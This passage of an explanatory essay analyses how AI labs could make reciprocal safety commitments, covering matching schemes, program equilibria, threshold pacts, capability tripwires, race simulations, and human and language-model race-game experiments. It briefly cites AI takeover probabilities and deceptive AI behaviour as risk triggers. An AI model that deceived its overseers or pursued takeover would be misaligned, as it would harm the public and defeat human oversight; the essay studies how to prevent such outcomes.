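The starting point is therefore worth disputing. *Pareto Improvement through Unilateral Matching of Public Good Contributions* (2014) concludes that a one-sided matching offer by itself benefits the donor who makes it and harms the recipient.

Suppose that, in the shared-safety example, B offers half a unit of safety for every unit A supplies but remains free to choose how much it contributes on top of that. A responds by raising its effort from 0.5 to 0.67. B then relies on A's extra effort and cuts its unconditional contribution from 0.5 to 0.11, so its total, including the match, is only 0.44. A's payoff falls from 0.625 to 0.58, while B's rises to 0.70.

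If the agreement instead required B to keep its original 0.5 and add the match to it, A would get 0.74 and B only 0.58. B would then refuse to make the offer, or would cut its safety budget before the talks began. A baseline based on spending before anyone expected an agreement would be harder to manipulate, but it would also reward the lab that had been less careful.

### When each promise depends on the other

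If A and B each promise only to be as careful as the other, their promises don't determine how careful they will be, because any equal level of safety, from zero to full, satisfies both. Some other pairs of promises cannot both be kept. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

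One solution is to give each promise an unconditional part. Guttman (1978), in *Understanding Collective Action*, modelled people who contribute to a public good in this way, and Guttman (1982), in *A Non-Cournot Model of Voluntary Collective Action*, extended the model. Everyone first announces a matching rate, *b*, and then chooses a flat contribution, *a*. With two contributors, the total is

*a*₁(1 + *b*₂) + *a*₂(1 + *b*₁).

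If you match my contributions at a rate of 1, each dollar I give buys two dollars' worth of the public good, which halves its price to me. I therefore give more, so you gain by offering to match.

If both labs in the examples match at a rate of 1, each supplies the sum of the two flat amounts. That sum is 1 in the winner-only example and 2/3 in the shared one, the same levels as before. The outcome in which both labs do nothing is no longer stable, because either lab would gain by offering a flat amount on its own.

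In Guttman's model, identical contributors choose a matching rate of 1 on their own, but only if a gain in wealth does not change how much of the public good they want. Otherwise the rate falls as the group grows. In one of his calculations, it drops to about a third with 100 contributors who each spend 1% of their income on the good. Rates also fall when the benefits spread imperfectly, as in Guttman's example of a firm's research that is worth a dollar to the firm but only 50 cents to the others. The same would apply to safety research that reaches rivals late or incomplete. Large groups would then match at rates close to zero, although the best rate is around a half.

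Guttman relies on repeated interaction to make contributors keep their matching offers, since nobody would believe a contributor's next offer after it broke the last one. He does not model enforcement. This is weak protection in a race that may have no next round. His contributors must also know one another's contributions, matching rates and demand for the public good. According to Cornes and Rübbelke, matching works as intended if everyone decides how much to contribute based on the price of the public good after matching. A lab that would do no safety work at any matching rate does not meet this condition.

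### Promises that respond to promises

Another way to avoid the circularity is to make each commitment depend on the other side's commitment instead of its action. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before choosing a move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both can submit the same short program, which cooperates if the two programs are identical and defects otherwise.

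In the opening section's first game, each developer would get 70 if both submitted such a program. A developer that submitted anything else would face a hasty rival and get at most 56. Mutual care is therefore an equilibrium, even though the developers play only once and never see each other's move. The comparison of the two texts always finishes, so neither program has to wait for the other's output.

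Kalai and colleagues generalise the idea to what they call commitment devices. One of their examples is a divorce in which each spouse can hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is otherwise aggressive. If the lawyers know each other's type, both spouses hiring flexible lawyers is an equilibrium. The shops can also avoid their contradiction if every permitted advertisement sets a definite price for each advertisement the competitor might place.

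Their commitment folk theorem covers any two-player game with a finite number of moves. For each game, they construct a set of commitment devices whose equilibria produce every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least its security level. That level is the payoff a player can still get when the other tries to minimize it. The devices are voluntary, so either player may play the game without committing.

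The theorem shows that good agreements are possible, but it does not determine which agreement the developers will reach. In the opening section's first game, where the security level is 56, the equilibrium outcomes include both developers being careful, both being hasty, and B always being careful while A is hasty one time in three. The last of these gives A about 73 and B about 57. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a property office with many contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think talking beforehand would usually be enough for the parties to settle on the same contract, which may be true of two parties with similar interests.

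Labs find it harder to agree when they can renegotiate. Suppose A adopts a charter that commits it to care towards any lab with an identical charter and haste towards others, and B holds out for the lopsided deal. If neither changes its charter, both get 56. Both would gain from rewriting their charters, and if B expects A to give in, B loses nothing by holding out. To prevent this, A must be unable to change its charter, or B must at least believe that it is.

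Identical wording is also a fragile test, because one extra space would make two cooperative programs defect against each other. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that usually simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does against it. With a small probability it cooperates without simulating, which stops the two programs from simulating each other forever. Oesterheld likens it to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that programs that work by simulation treat two opponents alike if they act alike, however they are written. They suggest that program games can also model institutions that are transparent to each other.

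Applied to AI labs, these results mean that lab A need not measure lab B's safety budget if it can instead read the rule that sets the budget and be sure that B will follow it. A program carries out its own rule, but a company's directors and staff can ignore its charter. Someone would therefore still have to check what the lab does, unless the lab handed the decision to a party it could not overrule.

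Labs also have information about their own models that they would rather not share with competitors. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* lets players disclose private information only if the other side commits to something in return. It gives cases where the option to disclose conditionally makes an efficient outcome possible but the option to disclose unconditionally does not. For instance, a lab might share alarming test results only with rivals that have committed to sharing theirs.

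### Waiting until enough others join

A lab may be willing to put effort into safety if enough other labs do too. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes people who act once a certain number or proportion of others have acted. A small change in these thresholds can greatly change how many people act. Suppose one of five labs will adopt safety measures whatever the others do, and the other four will follow once one, two, three and four labs have done so, respectively. All five end up adopting them. If the lab that was waiting for one other lab waits for two instead, only the first lab adopts them.

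This happens because each lab waits for others to act. If the labs instead sign an agreement that takes effect only when enough of them have signed, a willing lab can sign without risk, because it isn't bound until the others are.

A membership threshold can also discourage free-riding. Suppose the shared-safety example has a third identical lab, C. Labs in the pact choose their effort to maximise their combined payoff, and any lab outside the pact maximises its own.

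| Labs in the pact | Total safety | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – | 0.760 |
| A and B | 1.43 | 0.755 | 0.878 |
| A, B and C | 1.64 | 0.818 | – |

If A and B form a pact whatever C does, C stays out because it gets 0.878 outside the pact and would get 0.818 inside. But if the pact takes effect only when all three sign, C would get 0.760 by refusing, so it signs.

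The threat is believable here because A and B slightly prefer no pact to a pact of two. If a two-lab pact had been worth 0.77 to each of them, they would have been tempted to drop the condition after C refused, and C could have foreseen this and stayed out. A high threshold therefore works best when a smaller pact would not be worth having, but then one determined holdout can also prevent any agreement.

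The three labs are identical, so C wants the shared benefit of safety as much as A and B do. If C instead put little value on safety, it would lose little when the pact collapsed. The condition would then protect A and B from making the safety effort alone but give C no reason to sign.

### One minimum for everyone

Climate economists have made the fullest case for reciprocal promises. MacKay, Cramton and colleagues (2015) argue in *How to design climate negotiations* that individual commitments and reviews of progress will not solve the problem, but a common commitment, "I will if you will", can. In *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation*, Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft explain that each party has to contribute only if all the others must follow the same rule, which brings its own interest closer to the common good.

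Suppose A and B each propose a minimum level of safety, and the lower proposal binds both. A lab can no longer require more safety of its rival than of itself. If it lowers its proposal to save effort, it may also let its rival reduce safety by the same amount. Whatever its rival proposes, a lab can do no better than to propose full safety in the winner-only example and 2/3 in the shared example. The rule also avoids circularity, because any two proposals determine one minimum.

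Labs that differ are harder to satisfy. In the shared example, suppose safety work costs B twice as much as it costs A.

| Arrangement | Effort of A and B | Payoffs of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.57, 0.29 | 0.51, 0.59 |
| Both supply at least 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.63, 0.50 |
| Both accept the same cost for the last unit | 0.71, 0.35 | 0.53, 0.65 |

No common minimum that requires more safety from B would make B better off, because B already benefits from A doing most of the safety work. B would sign only if A compensated it. In the last row, the labs instead agree on a price, and each adds safety until the next unit would cost that much. A adds more because its safety work costs less, and both labs gain.

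Cramton and colleagues propose this kind of rule for emissions, a uniform carbon price that each country can implement as it chooses. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, but safety work has no comparable unit. AI labs might therefore have to settle for a cruder minimum, such as a required set of tests or a share of compute for safety, with side payments or exemptions where costs differ.

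Experimental evidence favours a simple common rule. In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) had groups of four people in differing situations negotiate contributions to a public good. The instructions never mentioned climate change. According to a summary in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, groups that negotiated a uniform minimum did significantly and substantially better than groups that negotiated individual commitments or a complex common one. But the contracts were binding, so the experiment did not test whether people keep their agreements.

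### Acting at a capability threshold

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if an AI model has a specified capability, its developer must delay deployment or further development until specified safeguards are in place.

His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The tripwire is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. This person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A developer whose model crossed the tripwire could deploy it only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice. It would also have to store the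 model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

The promise depends on a fact about a model, so it is not circular. People who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive can still agree on what to do if they do. Those who expect them soon get safeguards soon if they are right, while sceptics commit to little more than running tests. Developers can also use the condition to plan their safety budgets, since they know roughly what they will need and can forecast when.

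Testing whether a model has reached a tripwire is difficult, however. A model that fails a test might pass with better prompts, more tools or further training, so the Carnegie Endowment primer recommends leaving a buffer by requiring safeguards when tests suggest the tripwire is near. Developers may also change the tripwire as they approach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers triggers that someone might have written in 2020, such as deceptive behaviour by an AI system. It contends that models have since met or nearly met them, and that companies should now pause as if they had made those commitments.

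Even a well-designed tripwire limits only the party that pledges it and does not change the incentives of a rival who ignores it. In the winner-only example, suppose A's model crosses the threshold and A's pledge requires full safety, while B has made no pledge. The outcome is the same as when B delivered 75% of a promised match. A gains nothing from its pledge, although the lower chance of disaster benefits everyone else.

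A tripwire also tends to bind the frontrunner first, while a laggard whose models are still below the threshold can continue at full speed. The race-or-pause model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* includes such a situation, called Subversion. The frontrunner fears a catastrophe and would pause even if its rival raced, but the laggard sees a small chance to overtake and keeps racing. As in Gan's scenario with an 80% chance of catastrophe, the laggard would not believe a threat to resume racing, because the frontrunner would rather stay paused. Only a commitment that forced the frontrunner to carry out the threat could change the laggard's mind.

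Another situation in the model, called Trust, is a Stag Hunt like the riskier game in the opening section, so a conditional promise doesn't need a penalty to enforce it. The states only need a reliable way to learn that both have paused.

Karnofsky acknowledges that responsible developers might keep their promises while irresponsible ones rush ahead. He suggests that early voluntary pledges include an escape clause, releasing a developer if someone who had not made the same commitments was close to building a more capable model. The clause is meant to protect the developer, but it can also work as a threat. If A's exit would return both labs to the 0.5 they choose without a pledge, B can expect a payoff of 0.25 from ignoring the safety standard and 0.5 from adopting it.

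This works only if A can tell both how capable B's models are and whether B is keeping to the standard, so the escape clause again depends on observing rivals. The clause also fails to cover a careless rival that is far behind, and a developer that wants to be released from its promise may be quick to conclude that a competitor is close.

A stronger agreement would combine several forms of commitment. Every signatory would keep to the same safety minimum once its models reached a stated capability, and the agreement would take effect only when every lab near that capability had signed. The Carnegie Endowment primer argues that voluntary pledges alone are unlikely to keep risks low. It calls for regulation, and probably international coordination, because a given capability becomes cheaper over time and the number of developers who would have to sign keeps growing.

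## Do players match each other's safety choices in simulations and experiments?

The models in earlier sections assume that developers know their payoffs and work out their best reply. Real decision-makers may instead copy whoever has done well, or match a rival out of fairness or fear, and simulations and experiments allow for this. In most of them, players see whether a rival's last move was safe, but not how much the rival spends on safety.

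### When successful strategies spread by imitation

In evolutionary game theory, players follow simple strategies and tend to copy the strategies of others who earn more. Han and colleagues apply this to their race with 100 simulated developers who meet in pairs. Some always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they start with SAFE and then copy their rival's previous move.

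A developer with payoff *f*ₐ copies another with payoff *f*ᵦ with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(*f*ᵦ − *f*ₐ))),

where β measures how strongly success guides imitation. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random.

In the main example, the two developers share an income of 4 in each round, in proportion to their speed. A SAFE move costs 1. An UNSAFE move is free and 1.5 times as fast, but it risks a setback that wipes out the developer's payoff. The first developer to finish wins 10,000, or the two split it if they finish together.

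In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the income along the way. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to a developer that wins alone at normal speed. An unsafe winner finishes sooner, so its payoff per round is 1.5 times as high, or 150. A 60% risk of a setback lowers its expected payoff to 60.

| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| **A is unsafe** | 60, 0 | 30, 30 |

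This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and imitation leads the population to unsafe development. More generally, if unsafe work is *s* times as fast as safe work, developers are better off when all are safe if the setback risk exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. Imitation favours safety only if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers choose to be unsafe although they would all earn more by being safe. With five developers instead of two, the zone extends up to 94%, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others.

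Copying a rival's safety choices does not help in a short race. A conditionally safe developer that faces an unsafe one falls half a step behind in the first round. It then matches its rival's speed but never catches up, so it loses the prize just as an always-safe developer would.

In a very long race, the income from each round matters more than the distant prize. Matching a rival's safety choices is then much more effective, because an unsafe developer gains an advantage over a conditionally safe one only in the first round. If nobody detects unsafe work, imitation favours the always-safe strategy over the always-unsafe one when the setback risk is above 64%. The threshold for the conditionally safe strategy is only 25%, but it rises to 50% if one developer's disaster also destroys its rival's payoff, because safe developers then lose some of the benefit of their caution.

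### How detection changes the outcome

In each round, a developer that works unsafely is detected with probability *q* and loses its income for that round. In a short race, this penalty does not change the thresholds, because one round's income is tiny compared with the prize. Han and colleagues get the same result when a detected developer also loses its income in later rounds.

In a very long race, detection matters a great deal. The table applies their formulas to the main example.

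| Detection probability, *q* | Developers earn more if all are safe | Imitation favours always safe | Imitation favours conditionally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Risk above 50% | Risk above 64% | Risk above 25% |
| 0.1 | Above 49% | Above 56% | Above 25% |
| 0.3 | Above 45% | Above 34% | Above 23% |
| 0.5 | Above 33% | At any risk | Above 17% |

Detection mainly helps developers that are always safe, because they take the whole market for the round when an unsafe rival loses its share. With *q* at 0.5, safety spreads even when the risk is so low that developers would earn more by hurrying. Han and colleagues regard this as over-regulation and suggest less monitoring in such cases. However, they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out any harm to the public.

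The detection probability, *q*, represents a penalty and does not affect what rivals can see. Conditionally safe developers always see their rival's previous move, even when *q* is zero. The model therefore cannot show whether developers would be more careful if they saw each other's conduct more clearly.

### Pledges that developers are free to decline

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), by Han and three co-authors, proposes a way to avoid penalising useful risk-taking. Developers can choose whether to enter a binding agreement to act safely. Other developers or an institution then punish only those who break the agreement. Han and his co-authors conclude that this approach produces socially beneficial outcomes in every short-race scenario they consider.

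The payoffs in the short-race table suggest why. Suppose a pledge takes effect only when both developers sign, and otherwise both play UNSAFE. Two signers get 50 each, while any other pair gets 30 each. A developer never does worse by signing and does better if the other signs too, so pledging can spread even if few developers sign at first.

The sanction has to remove the gain from signing and then cheating. At a setback risk of 60%, a cheater expects 60 instead of the 50 from complying, so a sanction worth more than 10 is enough. At a risk of 40%, a cheater expects 90, so the sanction must exceed 40. If only half of all breaches are detected, the sanction must be twice as large.

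When the risk is only 20%, two unsafe developers each expect a payoff of 60 and have no reason to sign a safety pledge. A penalty on all unsafe work would reduce their expected payoffs to 50 each, but a penalty for breaking a pledge would not affect them. This freedom not to pledge is a weakness if their unsafe work endangers people outside the race.

### When developers respond to a visible regulator

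Companies may also adjust their safety to how closely regulators watch them. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private regulators to the race model. Each regulator chooses whether to invest in good detection tools, and the companies see this choice before they choose between safe and unsafe development. A company may be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when the regulator has invested in these tools.

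In the main example, a thorough regulator detects 60% of unsafe companies and a lax one detects none. Being thorough costs the regulator 1. The government can pay regulators a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company they catch, or pay every regulator 1.2 and take the money back if the regulator misses unsafe work. Bova and colleagues call the second scheme a vigilant incentive. The table gives a regulator's payoff from being thorough, followed by its payoff from being lax.

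| Companies' behaviour | Bounty | Vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1, 0 | 0.2, 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28, 0 | −0.57, 0 |
| Safe only under a thorough regulator | −1, 0 | 0.2, 0 |

The bounty fails because companies behave safely when they see a thorough regulator, which leaves the regulator with nobody to catch. Raising the bounty to 2 would make thoroughness profitable against companies that are always unsafe, but not against those that respond to the regulator. The vigilant incentive rewards thoroughness against companies that respond because it pays the regulator for deterrence.

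Even under the vigilant incentive, a lax regulator earns 1.2 and a thorough one only 0.2 if companies become safe out of habit. Bova and colleagues find that regulators may then become lax, which allows unsafe development to return. The simulated companies respond to the regulator's effort but never see how much their rivals invest in safety.

### People in a race game

Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a two-player version of the race in an online experiment, which they reported in July 2026. In each round, a safe choice moved a participant's company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Unsafe choices also earned more points immediately, as the table of points per round shows.

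| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Participant chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from the fifth on there was a 20% chance that it ended. The player who was ahead won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Only a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

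The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the predictions that participants would make fewer unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% treatment and 56.4% in the 90% treatment.

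The maximum risk may have mattered so little because the rules make even a small lead very valuable. In a nine-round race, two players who are always safe get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice and the other doesn't respond, the unsafe player wins the whole prize, with an expected payoff of about 103 points in the 60% treatment and 99 in the 90% treatment.

In the 10% treatment, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more than in the other two treatments. But the researchers added this treatment only after seeing the earlier results, and they ran the treatments on different dates. South Africans made up 69% of the participants in the 10% treatment and 23% in the 60% treatment. The lower risk may therefore not be the only reason for the difference.

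### Did participants copy their rivals?

The evidence of matching comes from exploratory analysis. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. In the two most detailed versions of the main regression, the coefficients on the rival's previous choice are 0.640 and 0.607. For someone who had just played Safe, either coefficient would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

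A different regression, which the researchers had specified in advance to study risk preferences, gives a weaker result. It allows some pairs to be more prone to unsafe play than others throughout the race. The coefficient on the rival's last choice is 0.282, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 57%, and is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.057). Part of the larger estimate may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs instead of round-by-round copying. But a pair may be prone to unsafe play because its members copied each other early on, in which case this regression understates matching.

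The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is also mixed, although the paper's title emphasises it. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being further behind made an unsafe choice more likely, but this effect is barely significant in one version of the main regression and not significant in the other. When the participant's own last choice was Unsafe, the estimated effect of being further behind was to make another unsafe choice less likely.

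Participants in every treatment saw their rival's last choice, accumulated payoff, accumulated risk and position in the race, so the experiment cannot show how seeing this information affected their choices. Seeing a rival choose Unsafe may prompt a participant to do the same, but without this information, participants might have assumed their rivals were choosing Unsafe and chosen it even more often.

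### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse*, released in August 2026, reports how seven language models played the two-player game. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, which produced 60 sequences of choices per model.

The researchers also estimated what best predicted each model's next choice. They fitted a statistical model to its decisions, using the rival's last choice, the player's own last choice, the gap between the players, the maximum risk and the round number. The last column of the table gives the share of these factors' total weight that went to the rival's last choice.

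| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Weight of the rival's last choice |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73% to 83% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but its choices depended little on its rival's last choice. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe much less often than people did, but its choices depended on its rival's last choice about as much as people's did.

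The figure for Claude Opus 5 is misleading. The model almost always chose Unsafe at low risk and almost never at high risk. It was playing a copy of itself, so its rival's choice largely reflected the risk level. The model may therefore have matched its rival's choices without responding to them. The human figure also warrants caution because the five factors together predicted people's choices only slightly better than chance.

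A language model can give a valid answer without understanding the game. In a detailed test of understanding, another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and gave correct expected payoffs in 17% of cases. This model was not one of the seven in the table, so the test does not measure how well those seven understood the game.

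Small changes in the instructions can also affect choices more than the rules of the game do. For the models that the researchers tested with different personas, replacing the most cautious persona with the most risk-seeking one raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. An AI system's advice to a lab on how to respond to a rival might therefore depend more on the system's instructions than on the rival's conduct. The researchers describe all these findings as exploratory. As in the human experiment, players always learned their rival's previous choice, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of visibility.

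### Do people match when they have nothing to gain?

In a repeated race, a player may copy a rival to influence what the rival does next. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) removed this motive in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* by having people play a public goods game only once.

The 44 participants played in groups of four. Each received 20 tokens and could keep them or put them into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 to each member, so contributing one cost the giver 0.6 but earned the group 1.6. A selfish player would contribute nothing, whatever the others did.

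Participants first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would give. They then filled in a table with the amount they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three. In each group, one randomly chosen member's table determined that member's actual contribution, so each table was a kind of conditional commitment, and participants had a reason to fill it in honestly.

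Half of the participants gave more when the others gave more. About 30% gave nothing whatever the others did, and 14% raised their contribution up to a point and then lowered it. Many people therefore match others even when it costs them money and cannot influence anyone's later choices.

Most players who matched others' contributions gave less than the others did, which can gradually undermine cooperation. If two players start by giving 20 tokens each, and each then gives 80% of what the other gave in the previous round, each gives only about 6.6 tokens five rounds later. A lab that matched only most of a rival's safety effort could start a similar decline. However, Fischbacher and colleagues studied students playing for small sums, and a company with shareholders may be less willing to match at its own expense.

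### Does better monitoring make people cooperate more?

Unlike the AI race experiments, some economic experiments vary what players can see. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2019), Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs under three kinds of monitoring. Some players saw past moves exactly. Others received reports that were sometimes wrong, and these were either shown to both players or private to each player.

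Players sustained cooperation under all three kinds of monitoring. When reports could be wrong, they used more complex strategies and were more lenient toward apparent breaches, which limited the damage from errors. Under a grim trigger strategy, a single false report ends cooperation for good, but a player who waits for two bad reports in a row is much less likely to stop cooperating by mistake.

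How accurately players observe each other's moves can still matter. In an earlier experiment, *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (2009), Aoyagi and Fréchette gave both players the same noisy signal of past moves and varied the amount of noise. Players earned less as the signal became noisier.

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied a related problem, in which a player may break an agreement by accident. In most of their treatments, the computer reversed one intended move in eight, and the other player saw the actual move but not the intended one. Each round had a seven-in-eight chance of being followed by another. Where the payoffs made cooperation possible in equilibrium, the successful strategies did not involve retaliation after a single uncooperative move, and many included later attempts to restore cooperation.

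These experiments suggest that AI labs might be able to maintain mutual restraint despite occasional false alarms from audits, provided they did not treat every alarm as proof of cheating. But waiting for a second bad signal is riskier for a lab than for a player in these experiments, who usually loses only a little money by waiting. By the time a lab sees a second sign that its rival is racing, it may already have lost the lead it needs to respond.

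## How much risk could verified safety spending remove?

Players in the experiments chose only between a safe and an unsafe move, so the experiments can't show how much danger a given safety budget removes. The economist Li Gan estimates this for a hypothetical race in two working papers dated November 2026. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares rules on how much compute labs must devote to safety with rules on how fast they may go. *Agreements Have a Clock* works out how long two countries could sustain a monitored pause and whether verified safety research would prolong it.

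Neither paper models a developer that can see a rival's safety budget and adjust its own in response. Labs in the first paper choose only their speed, and countries in the second watch only for a secret return to capability research.

### From compute to lower risk

The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts at nearly all mental work. Compute doubles every six months. At full speed, each of three labs puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. Quadrupling a lab's capability research compute only doubles its pace, so halving the capability research share to 25% delays the end of the takeoff by four months.

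Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, that protects all later models. If a lab spends a share *s* of its compute on safety, the stock grows each month by

0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5√(*s*/0.05)).

At the usual 5% of compute, a month of safety research removes about 8.3% of all later hazard. Raising the share to 25% takes five times as much compute but builds knowledge only 1.6 times as fast, partly because of diminishing returns and partly because half of the learning at the usual share comes from studying deployed models, which needs no dedicated compute.

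The hazard rate at any moment is

(danger of the current model + danger per step forward × speed) × exp(−*S*).

A slower lab has more safety knowledge by the time it builds its most dangerous models, but it also spends longer exposed to each model along the way. In the baseline, the first effect is larger.

The length of the takeoff, the number of labs and the main risk figures come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its scenario, the chance of irreversible AI takeover is 75% if the takeoff runs at full speed and about 40% if regulators cap each company's risk. The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example". Gan treats the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff and uses the fall from 75% to 40% to work out how productive safety research must be. Most of the other inputs, such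 as the size of the commercial prize, are Gan's own assumptions.

### A rule on safety or a rule on speed

If every lab must spend 25% of its compute on safety, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75.0% to 53.6%. Adding a common limit on capability research lowers it to 4.1%. But the limit alone, with safety left at 5%, lowers it to 5.8%.

That limit, which would maximise the labs' joint payoff, is also close to a ban on capability research. It allows only 0.06% of compute for such research and stretches the takeoff to 69 months. If the delay is capped at 12 months, the best common limit is 7.7% of compute, and the risk is 47%. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need roughly a year to catch up if American labs halted.

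The table compares these rules at two levels of full-speed risk. Gan reports the 75%, 53.6%, 47%, 5.8% and 4.1% risks in the first column and the 25% and 3.8% risks in the second. The remaining figures come from applying the model's formulas.

| Rule for every lab | Risk if full speed carries 75% | Risk if full speed carries 25% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 25% |
| 25% on safety, if research stays at 50% | 46% | 12% |
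| 25% on safety, if research rises to 75% | 53.6% | 15% |
| Research limited to 7.7% (12-month delay) | 47% | 12% |
| Research limited to 7.7%, with 25% on safety | 16% | 4% |
| Labs' best common limit, no deadline | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Labs' best common limit, with 25% on safety | 4.1% | – |

When labs can delay for only a year, a safety rule and a speed rule each reduce risk by a similar amount. Together they reduce it far more, because the additional research has an extra year to build knowledge before the most dangerous models arrive. The speed rule is clearly more effective than the safety rule only if labs can delay for several years.

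The timing of safety work matters too. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a single lab that takes extra safety compute from its customers and leaves its speed unchanged. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff. If the lab does more of the safety work early, the risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. Safety knowledge gained early protects more future models, so an auditor who checked only total spending at the end would miss the effect of timing.

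### Why labs speed up when they are safer

A lab weighs the gain from finishing a month sooner against the hazard this adds. It gains 0.25% of its expected payoff from receiving the payoff earlier, and another 2.5% from being more likely to win the commercial prize. The lab bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, since each of the three labs is responsible for a third of the total. It therefore slows down only if another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by about 8.3%, which is three times the combined gain of 2.75%.

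A common limit delays all the labs equally, so no lab's chance of winning changes, and together they bear all of the hazard. For the labs as a group, a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by just 0.25%.

The safety share does not appear in either threshold. More safety knowledge leaves less hazard for a delay to remove, so racing becomes more attractive. In the baseline, labs with a 25% safety share raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the most the rule allows. The added speed cancels about a quarter of the risk reduction they would have had at an unchanged speed.

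Labs may not go that far in practice, because spending 25% of their compute on safety and 75% on research leaves none for customers. The labs in Gan's model accept this because their payoffs exclude revenue during the takeoff, but real labs need that revenue to pay for their compute. The 46% and 53.6% in the table are therefore better read as the ends of a range, with the outcome depending on how much customer business labs would sacrifice for speed.

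The same omission prevents the model from predicting how much labs would voluntarily spend on safety. Labs in the model earn nothing from serving customers, so if they could choose, they would move all their customer compute into safety. The model can estimate the effect of a safety requirement, but not whether labs would match each other's safety budgets.

Gan finds that publishing capability research would remove the incentive to race, but monitoring safety budgets would not. If every lab released all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard its research added. The labs would then slow to the same pace as under the common limit. In practice, labs publish late and incompletely, and publishing also helps foreign rivals, which this version of the model omits.

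### What one lab can achieve alone

If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two respond by cutting theirs from 50% to only 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction from limiting all three labs to 0.06%. Most of the drop to 57% comes from the first lab's own cut, since the risk would fall to about 61% even if its rivals did not respond.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab restrains itself | Risk if all do |
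|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

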